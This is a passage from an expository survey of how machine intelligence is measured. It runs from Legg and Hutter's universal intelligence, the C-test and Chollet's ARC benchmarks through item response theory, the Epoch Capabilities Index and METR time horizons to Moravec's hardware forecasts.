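Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already used a related idea in 1998 to build a test that people could take. The C-test consists of letter series much like those in IQ tests, but the difficulty of each is calculated. Among the examples that Legg and Hutter reprint, the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips forward (a, c, e, g).

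Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the C-test uses a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also counts a program's running time. The designers kept only series for which one explanation was clearly simpler than the others, so that each had one defensible answer. Legg and Hutter regarded the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far produced a usable test.

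They objected that the person taking the C-test only watches. The series doesn't change in response to what the test-taker does, so the test cannot measure how well someone explores or plans. The calculation also took a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of a program of 15 symbols meant running more than 2 trillion programs. A "big switch" like Sanghi and Dowe's would probably do well on letter series too.

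### Computing the score, and the language that decides it

Universal intelligence has the same calculation problem on a larger scale. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires trying all the shorter ones, but some of those never stop, and no general method can identify them all. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists this as one of the definition's two major limitations. Legg and Hutter argued that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

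The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. The reference machine is in effect the language that programs are written in, and a program's length depends on its language. In a language designed for handling lists, environments made of lists have short programs and so carry more weight. Suppose that in another language the maze in the table had a complexity of 1 and the lit button a complexity of 3. A would then score 1/8 and B would score 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so B would be the more intelligent agent, even though neither had changed.

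Legg and Hutter had a partial answer. Any general-purpose language can imitate another using a translation program, so complexities in the two languages differ by no more than the length of the translator. But a translator of only 10 bits could change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and natural choices of language, but admitted they had no elegant solution.

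*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter wrote with Jan Leike, shows how bad the problem can get. It gives a set of weights that puts 99.9 per cent on one component and spreads the rest in the usual way, yet still counts as universal in the technical sense. A universal intelligence score therefore means little unless the tester also names the reference machine.

Others objected to giving simpler environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Brundage complained that the weights ignore economic relevance. These critics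 all need another way to weight an infinite set of environments, and any such method would bring back the human choices that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that doesn't require calculating complexities. They wrote the environments as programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, and had a computer choose the bits at random. Each extra bit halves a particular program's chance of appearing, so short programs turn up about as often as the definition's weights require. An agent's average reward over the sampled programs, which Legg and Veness called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), estimates its universal intelligence.

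They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, since it might never stop. They also ran every environment twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score about zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The simplest acted at random, and the next remembered the average reward for each action. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much each action is worth in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, was a workable approximation of AIXI. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents' scores rose in that order, as Legg and Veness had expected. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs.

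The ranking barely changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the reference machine, such as how many symbols it could use. This only mildly supports the view that any sensible machine would do, because all the variations were on one machine. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only one data point. They also checked the test against their own opinion of which agents were more intelligent. This is hard to avoid for simple programs, but such opinions are harder to rely on for agents that nobody has ranked.

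### People and Q-learning take the same test

If universal intelligence works as a common scale, people should score higher on it than a simple algorithm. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) checked this in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, using a simplified version of a test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed. The player moves around a small network of cells that also contains two characters, Good and Evil, each following a repeating pattern of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The player has to work out which character is which and then predict where Good will go next.

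Twenty people from a university department and a Q-learning program each completed seven exercises, with 3 to 9 cells per exercise and 350 moves in total. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have revealed which agent was Evil. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

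People and Q-learning both did worse on more complex patterns, so the calculated complexity did predict difficulty to some extent. But the experimenters didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test failed to reflect the real difference between people and the program. Q-learning had some advantages: the team had tried 400 settings and used the best, and the people, unlike the program, could not erase their memory between exercises. The team thought the main fault was probably in the weights, which favour simple environments and so produce many short repeating patterns and hardly any situations that call for social skill or for knowledge built up over time. Legg and Veness suspected that the program did well because random patterns suit algorithms.

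Another reading is that people don't have much universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter raised this possibility in 2007, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. The equation doesn't determine which reading is correct. Anyone who rejects the result because people are obviously more intelligent than Q-learning is judging by human intelligence, the standard that universal intelligence was supposed to replace. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted to test more algorithms, as well as children and apes, and suggested calling the new discipline "universal psychometrics".

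### Skill and the price of skill

Chollet openly used human intelligence as the standard. He argued that it is broad but still specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, none of which drove human evolution, but could not survive on Venus. He concluded that a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and that the human range is the one researchers can meaningfully assess.

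Chollet's main objection was to measuring skill alone. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other things. A chess program gives no such evidence, because its makers may have supplied the skill through priors, meaning knowledge they build in, or experience, meaning training data. His extreme case is a program that stores a huge number of game situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game but would be useless for anything else.

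He also used real examples, such as OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks. In his formal version, the system practises a task and then produces a program for it, and the tester runs that program on new situations. He takes the shortest program that does the task well enough and asks where the information in it came from:

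- Priors, P, are the share of that information that the system had before practice began.
- Experience, E, is the useful new information that practice provides, as a proportion of the same total. Repetition counts against a system that didn't take the information in the first time.
- Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share still missing after combining what the system had at the start with the simplest program that handles all the practice examples perfectly.

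For one task and one course of practice, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill × the value of the task × GD / (P + E), where GD is the generalization difficulty, P is the system's prior knowledge and E is its experience. He then averages over all the courses of practice that lead to the required skill, and over tasks.

| System | Bits built in | Bits from practice | Bits still missing | GD / (P + E) |
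|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 |
| Slow learner, which needs repetition | 20 | 80 | 40 | 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40 |
| System with most of the answer built in | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05 |

A test of skill would give all three the same score. If the simplest program that fits the practice examples also handles every new situation, generalization difficulty (GD) and the score are both zero, however skilled the system is. Chollet illustrates the opposite case with three points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled false and 0.15 is labeled true. The shortest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

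This formula also measures information in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so no one can calculate the score exactly, and it depends somewhat on the reference machine. Chollet acknowledged that the value of each task is also a human judgment. He didn't claim that his definition was the only correct one, and he intended the formula mainly as a guide to designing better tests.

### How the ARC puzzles limit preparation

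ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, was François Chollet's attempt at such a test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, coloured blocks might float at different heights in every "before" grid and rest on the bottom in every "after" grid.

To hold priors fixed, Chollet limited the puzzles to knowledge he thought people have from birth. He took this knowledge from the psychological theory of Core Knowledge, which covers objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what those mean. To hold experience fixed, he included only a handful of examples with each puzzle and hid the puzzles that count towards the official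 score from both developers and their systems.

If everyone has about the same priors and the same practice, differences in score should come from differences in efficiency. This works for people and for programs that start with little knowledge. Chollet added that no one should use a test like this for AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Today's language models surely have such priors, because they learn from a large part of everything people have written.

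### Replies to Chollet

Legg and Hutter rejected efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence twelve years before Chollet proposed it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, no one would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But they were thinking of computing resources, whereas Chollet's P and E measure information. They accepted that their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from data.

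Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet mainly about built-in knowledge. They considered an imaginary machine that answers everything from a gigantic table, and wrote that they "simply do not care" how it works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Chollet's formula would give the same machine a score near zero. His definition is more useful for predicting how a machine will cope with a task its makers never imagined, though Legg and Hutter's may be enough for someone who only wants the work done.

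Other critics think his definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring skill at those puzzles. This objection applies more to ARC than to the formula, which covers any range of tasks. But since no one can calculate the formula, most people know Chollet's definition through ARC scores.

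### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

ARC later became known as ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the benchmark and its competitions. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles, and that at least one of them solved each puzzle. AI systems did poorly at first, but by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

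ARC-AGI-2 was meant to resist systems that had beaten the first version with large amounts of compute. Every puzzle in it was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24 per cent on the private set. But by March 2026 both versions were effectively saturated, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The article attributed this largely to scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, but said that models had also made real breakthroughs.

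ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small video games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes games in which the player has to explore, plan and sometimes work out what the goal is. The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time it plays. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the benchmark as beaten when a system is at least as efficient as people on unseen games, averaged over the whole private set. This follows Chollet's definition directly, since moves are a rough count of experience. Action efficiency doesn't include computation between moves, so a system can use any amount of compute on each move without lowering its score.

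Scores rose quickly. When the benchmark came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In July the ARC Prize Foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a verified 30.16 per cent. On 3 September 2026 it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, records earlier moves and sends back the model's choices.

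ARC Prize verifies a score by running the test itself on hidden material. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, teams report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on public games, and the foundation doesn't normally check them.

### What a high score shows

The lower Astra score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and which ARC Prize uses to compare them. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long game. The Next Web (September 2026) reported the gap under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the benchmark, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence).

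The 37-point gap doesn't by itself make the higher score illegitimate. Chollet's scheme treats the harness as part of the system, so what matters is how much it adds to the system's priors. A harness that only helps a model remember what it has seen is like a notebook. It contains almost no information about any particular game, and a person who did better with a notebook would still deserve the credit. A harness that contains strategies for these games would be different, because the skill would come from those built-in strategies.

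Two entries on the community board suggest how large that effect could be. In spring 2026, according to Hacker News' *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, the foundation's own entry with a general harness called OpenClaw scored 5.2 per cent, while another with "maximum human intelligence" built into the harness scored 95.3 per cent. If that description is accurate, most of the second score came from the people who wrote the harness. Someone comparing the two Astra scores therefore needs to know what the adapter contains as well as the percentages.

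The model's own priors are harder to deal with. Hidden games stop a model from memorising the answers, but they don't stop its makers from training it on thousands of similar games. The foundation made 25 of the games public, which gives developers clear examples to imitate. Chollet had criticised earlier video-game benchmarks because developers could use the level generators to produce unlimited practice material. No one can tell from a score whether any company has trained its models on imitations of ARC-AGI-3.

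The scores are still good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this kind, which no leading model could do in March. With OpenAI's harness, it does so about as efficiently as people. This is close to what Chollet asked for on experience, and the hidden games require some generalization. The scores provide little information about priors. No one has estimated P for a model trained on so much text, and without that estimate no one can tell whether Astra is more like the fast learner in the table or the system that had most of the answer built in.

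## Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory (IRT) needs only a table of test results, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's cannot be calculated exactly. If 40 per cent of a class solve a puzzle, the puzzle may be hard or the class may be weak. Psychologists use IRT to separate these explanations by estimating difficulty and ability together. Exam boards use it to build and score tests such as the SAT. Between 2016 and 2019 a few researchers, including Hernández-Orallo, tried it on AI systems. Two later measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, use formulas closely related to IRT's.

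### The curve for a single item

IRT gives each test-taker an ability, written θ (theta), and each item a curve that shows how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. The three-parameter logistic curve has this formula:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer. The chance parameter, c, is the probability that a very weak test-taker gets the item right by luck, for example 0.25 on a question with four options. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which P is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the curve rises at that point. Ability and difficulty share a scale on which 0 is usually the average test-taker's ability and one unit is one standard deviation.

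Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5, a difficulty of 3 and a chance parameter of 0.1. For a test-taker with an ability of 0, θ − b is −3, and multiplying by −1.5 gives 4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, P = 0.1 + 0.9 / 91, or about 0.11, nearly all of which is due to luck. For a test-taker with an ability of 3, θ − b is 0 and e^0 is 1, so P = 0.1 + 0.9 / 2 = 0.55.

The next table shows how the same item would behave with other values of discrimination.

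| Ability | Discrimination 1.5 | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

With a discrimination of 1.5, the item separates people just below an ability of 3 from people just above it, but with 0.5 it does so only weakly. With a discrimination of −1.5, weak test-takers do better than strong ones, which in a school exam might mean the teacher's answer key is wrong. Researchers who don't expect lucky guesses set c to 0, which gives the two-parameter curve.

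### Two unknowns from one table

The researcher starts out knowing only who got which item right. Birnbaum's method, a standard procedure from the 1960s, begins with a rough estimate of each person's ability, such as the number of correct answers. A computer treats these estimates as known and finds the curve for each item that best fits the answers. It then treats the curves as known and estimates the abilities again. It repeats the two steps until the estimates nearly stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. Two people with the same number of correct answers can end up with different ability estimates, because a correct answer on an item that discriminates well counts for more.

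This procedure also makes it possible to compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose three programs have taken two quizzes, with these results:

| Program | Quiz 1 | Quiz 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 50% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat each quiz as a single item with a discrimination of 1 and no lucky guesses. A program then scores 50 per cent when its ability equals the quiz's difficulty, 73 per cent when its ability is 1 higher and 27 per cent when it is 1 lower. If we set quiz 1's difficulty at 0, A has an ability of 0 and B has an ability of 1. B scored 27 per cent on quiz 2, so that quiz has a difficulty of 2. C scored 50 per cent on quiz 2, so its ability is also 2. That is 2 higher than A's, and C should score about 88 per cent on quiz 1.

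Setting quiz 1's difficulty to 0 is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. But the comparison depends entirely on B. If B's makers had trained it on the questions in quiz 1, its ability would look too high, quiz 2 would look too hard, and C's rating would be too high. When many programs have taken both quizzes, one misleading result distorts the ratings less.

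### Items that strong classifiers get wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories, such as patients with and without heart disease. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio, Martínez-Usó and Hernández-Orallo treated classifiers as test-takers and examples as test items. They ran 128 classifiers of 15 kinds and added seven artificial ones, including one that is always right, one that is always wrong and three that guess at random.

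One of their datasets was Cassini, an artificial set of 200 points in three categories. The group had deliberately mislabeled 20 of the points, and the fitted curves had negative discrimination for exactly those 20. The procedure had found the bad data using only the classifiers' right and wrong answers. Discrimination can be negative for a mislabeled point because a good classifier learns the true pattern and so disagrees with the wrong label, while a poor one sometimes agrees with it by accident.

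The group also used 270 real heart disease records, to which it had added no errors. The curves with negative discrimination usually belonged to people whose data resembled those of people in the opposite category. Some of these labels may be wrong and others may be correct but belong to unusual patients, and IRT can't distinguish the two cases.

These items distorted the ability estimates. Several classifiers received higher estimates than the one that was always right, because when weaker systems are more likely to get an item right, a correct answer counts as evidence of low ability. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues removed all such items and repeated the estimation, the perfect classifier ranked highest and the always-wrong one lowest. They thought that removing these items could make ability more reliable than accuracy for choosing the best classifier, though they wanted more analysis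 first. But if the strongest systems share a weakness, the items that reveal it will also show negative discrimination, and removing them would hide it.

The chance parameter didn't have its usual meaning either. With three categories, a guess should succeed about a third of the time, but the values for four sample points ranged from almost 0 to 0.71. The group concluded that for classifiers this parameter only helps the curve fit the data.

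Estimating difficulty also revealed differences between classifiers that average scores had hidden. On the heart data, a classifier that copies the labels of the two most similar known patients was 93 per cent accurate overall. It was the best of nine on easy and moderately hard cases but the second worst on the hardest ones. A random forest, which combines many simple decision procedures, was the most accurate on the hardest cases, at 83 per cent.

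The same four researchers published a longer account in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. *Data vs classifiers, who wins?* (2021) describes it as the most complete of the early applications because it set out a whole procedure for using IRT in machine-learning experiments.

### Difficulty and generality in video games

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) analysed whole games instead of single examples in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, whose final version appeared in a journal as *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020). They collected published results for about 40 techniques on 49 Atari games and counted a result as a success if it at least matched human performance. They then fitted two-parameter curves.

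The analysis had to exclude eight games at the start because every technique reached human level on *Krull* and none did on seven others, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. When every technique fails a game, the results don't show whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard.

Of the 41 games left, four had negative discrimination. *Tennis* had the highest estimated difficulty, 8.22, but its discrimination was −0.13, so better techniques were slightly less likely to succeed at it. The researchers suggest this may be because a program needs fairly elaborate play to win any points, but a crude one can avoid heavy losses by never serving. They found a similar pattern in 6 of the 154 game levels they analysed from a 2015 competition in general video-game playing.

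They also used difficulty to define a measure of generality. An ordinary pocket calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, but people still consider it a general tool for multiplication. They would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. The calculator with the short display fails because the problems are too hard, whereas the other fails on an arbitrary group of problems. The formula puts this into numbers:

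γ = 1 / Σ σ²

Here σ² is the variance of a system's results on games of one level of difficulty, and the sum runs over all levels. Suppose there are four easy games and four hard ones. Program A wins all the easy games and none of the hard ones, while program B wins two at each level. Both win half of their games. A's results don't vary within either level, so the sum is 0 and its generality is infinite. B's variance is 0.25 at each level, so its generality is 1 / 0.5, or 2. Generality has to be considered alongside ability, because a program that won all of the easiest games and no others would also have infinite generality.

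On both benchmarks, the more able techniques had more uneven results overall, but there was no clear correlation between ability and generality (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition). Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo took this as reassurance that progress hadn't come from specialisation, but it is equally a sign that progress hadn't made techniques more general. The individual estimates were also rough, because each group of similar difficulty had only about ten games.

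Their most practical suggestion was that competition organisers reuse some games from one year to the next. Organisers can then use their existing estimates of those games' difficulty and discrimination to rate new entrants. This puts champions from different years on a common scale even if they never play each other.

### Measuring a program against a thousand people

When ability is estimated from machine results, an ability of 0 stands for an average machine. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, built a scale from human results instead. Each item was a pair of sentences from a public dataset, and the test-taker had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is asleep on a train" implies "A man is sleeping" but neither implies nor contradicts "The man is going to work".

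Lalor and colleagues chose 180 pairs, each already labelled by five annotators. All five had agreed on half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed on the rest. For each half, the researchers paid 1,000 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the pairs, and kept the answers of the 976 and 983 who passed the attention checks. They discarded pairs with flat or irregular curves and a few whose meaning was unclear. One unclear pair was about soccer players and football players, which Americans would consider a contradiction but many other people would not. They kept 124 pairs.

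They then rated a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections.

| Correct label | Earlier annotators who agreed | Network's accuracy | Network's percentile among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies | 5 of 5 | 96.5% | 45th |
| Contradicts | 5 of 5 | 87.9% | 94th |
| Neither | 5 of 5 | 88.0% | 66th |
| Contradicts | 4 of 5 | 78.9% | 96th |
| Neither | 4 of 5 | 83.0% | 67th |

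The network was most accurate on the "implies" pairs, but ranked lowest against people on them. The "implies" pairs that the researchers kept were so easy that an average person had at least an 81 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, so a score of 96.5 per cent was ordinary. When the contradictions became harder, the network's accuracy fell by 9 points but its percentile hardly moved, which is how a measure of ability should behave. The accuracy figures cover a larger set of pairs than the percentiles, so the two don't come from exactly the same test. The people were users of one website in the United States, not a representative sample of the world's population.

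### When the population changes

IRT estimates difficulty from the responses of the programs that took the test. Suppose a benchmark contains photographs and number puzzles, and most early programs are bad at photographs. The photographs get high difficulties, and an early program that can handle them gets a high ability. Adding ten new programs with good vision lowers the photographs' estimated difficulty and the early program's estimated ability, although that program hasn't changed.

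Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that all their indicators depended on the population in this way. They suggested including programs whose relative strength is known in advance, such as random forests of increasing size. They also suggested deriving difficulty from the task itself, as the C-test does, and ADeLe later took a similar approach by rating questions on written scales. Item response theory also needs many results. Lalor and colleagues had nearly 1,000 answers to each item, while the Atari study had about 40.

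The other weakness is that IRT in its basic form summarizes ability as a single number. Lalor and colleagues found that their sentence pairs measured three abilities, one for each correct label, and they found no satisfactory curve for the harder "implies" pairs. A single scale would have reduced the network's percentile ranks, which ranged from the 45th to the 96th, to one figure somewhere in between. Versions of IRT with several abilities exist, but they are harder to fit and to interpret.

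### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes an index that rates AI models on one scale across many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They use whole benchmarks as items:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination in IRT. σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The formula is the IRT curve with the chance parameter set to 0, except that it predicts a percentage score instead of the result on one question. Ho and colleagues chose to predict percentage scores because many benchmarks publish only averages.

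They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. To ensure enough overlap between benchmarks, they left out models with scores on three or fewer. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about language, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent. On much harder benchmarks, the same gap in capability makes a much larger difference to the score.

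For convenience, Epoch's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave OpenAI's new model a score of 167, so Astra is almost as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An Epoch data insight from the same month estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

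A single number predicts benchmark results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average. The errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. In a related analysis for Epoch, Greg Burnham found that a second factor accounted for much of the remaining variation. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

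Because the index uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues think that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. The old scale was better at describing a trend than at detecting a change in it. It showed progress speeding up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold. When they tested the detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time.

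Ho and colleagues, who also used the scale to estimate algorithmic progress, acknowledge that they drew on IRT. They list the Atari study among earlier attempts to apply IRT to language models, although that study was about programs that play games. They don't cite Lalor and colleagues, whose work was on language.

### METR's time horizon

A capability of 2.65 has no meaning outside its own scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by replacing estimated difficulty with the time that skilled people need to complete a task. They credit Richard Ngo with the idea of describing AI capabilities by human working time. Psychologists had done something comparable for reading with the Lexile Framework, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) cites as an earlier example of tying an IRT ability estimate to an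 outside quantity.

METR's formula for the chance of success is:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI system's time horizon and β is the slope of the system's curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so the horizon is the length of task that the system completes half the time. If β is 1, the formula reduces to h / (h + t). A system with a horizon of one hour then has an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task, a 50 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour task.

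Only h and β have to be estimated from the AI system's results. Adding a new model to the table doesn't change the difficulty of any task, which removes the main weakness of population-based difficulty, but the measure depends on a population of people instead.

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds (choosing which of four files is a program) to eight hours or more (research engineering). They recorded over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. They estimated the time themselves for the 21 tasks with no human attempts. Human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI, explaining 83 per cent of the variation in the models' average success. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

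The human times are less reliable than they appear. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the ratings use only successful attempts, so they reflect only the people who could do the task. In a separate check on METR's own code, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, though someone who knows the project may need only minutes.

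Tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If the test happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single value. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with automatic scoring and no colleagues to consult. A model fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and the horizons for 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter.

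Recent models have made time horizons harder to measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

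The earlier study dropped eight Atari games for a similar reason. A tester can find the task length at which a system fails half the time only if the system fails enough of the tasks. New tasks would have to take skilled people several days each, and METR would have to pay several people to attempt each one. The Epoch index needs no human timings, so Epoch can extend it with any new benchmark that enough models have taken.

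Kwa and colleagues state that IRT inspired their method. They cite two textbooks on it and the 2019 article by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio, Martínez-Usó and Hernández-Orallo, but not Lalor and colleagues. The idea that distinguishes METR's time horizon, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, doesn't come from the 2019 article.

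## Separating hardware gains from algorithm gains

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon don't show how much of the improvement in AI came from more compute and how much from better algorithms. Anyone extending the trend needs to separate the two, because chips have become cheaper at a fairly steady pace for decades, while nobody can plan when a discovery will happen. Some early forecasters avoided the problem by looking only at hardware.

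### Moravec's comparison with the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, decided in the early 1970s that computers were far too weak even for simple vision. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing machines were powerful enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million, which electronics might close in ten years.

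Moravec's best-known calculation came twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He expected computers of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

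Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played roughly as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measure of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

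In one of the comments the journal printed alongside the paper, Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of brain cells instead of comparing volumes and arrived at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec thought computers were doubling in performance every year, and at that rate a hundredfold error delays the forecast by less than seven years.

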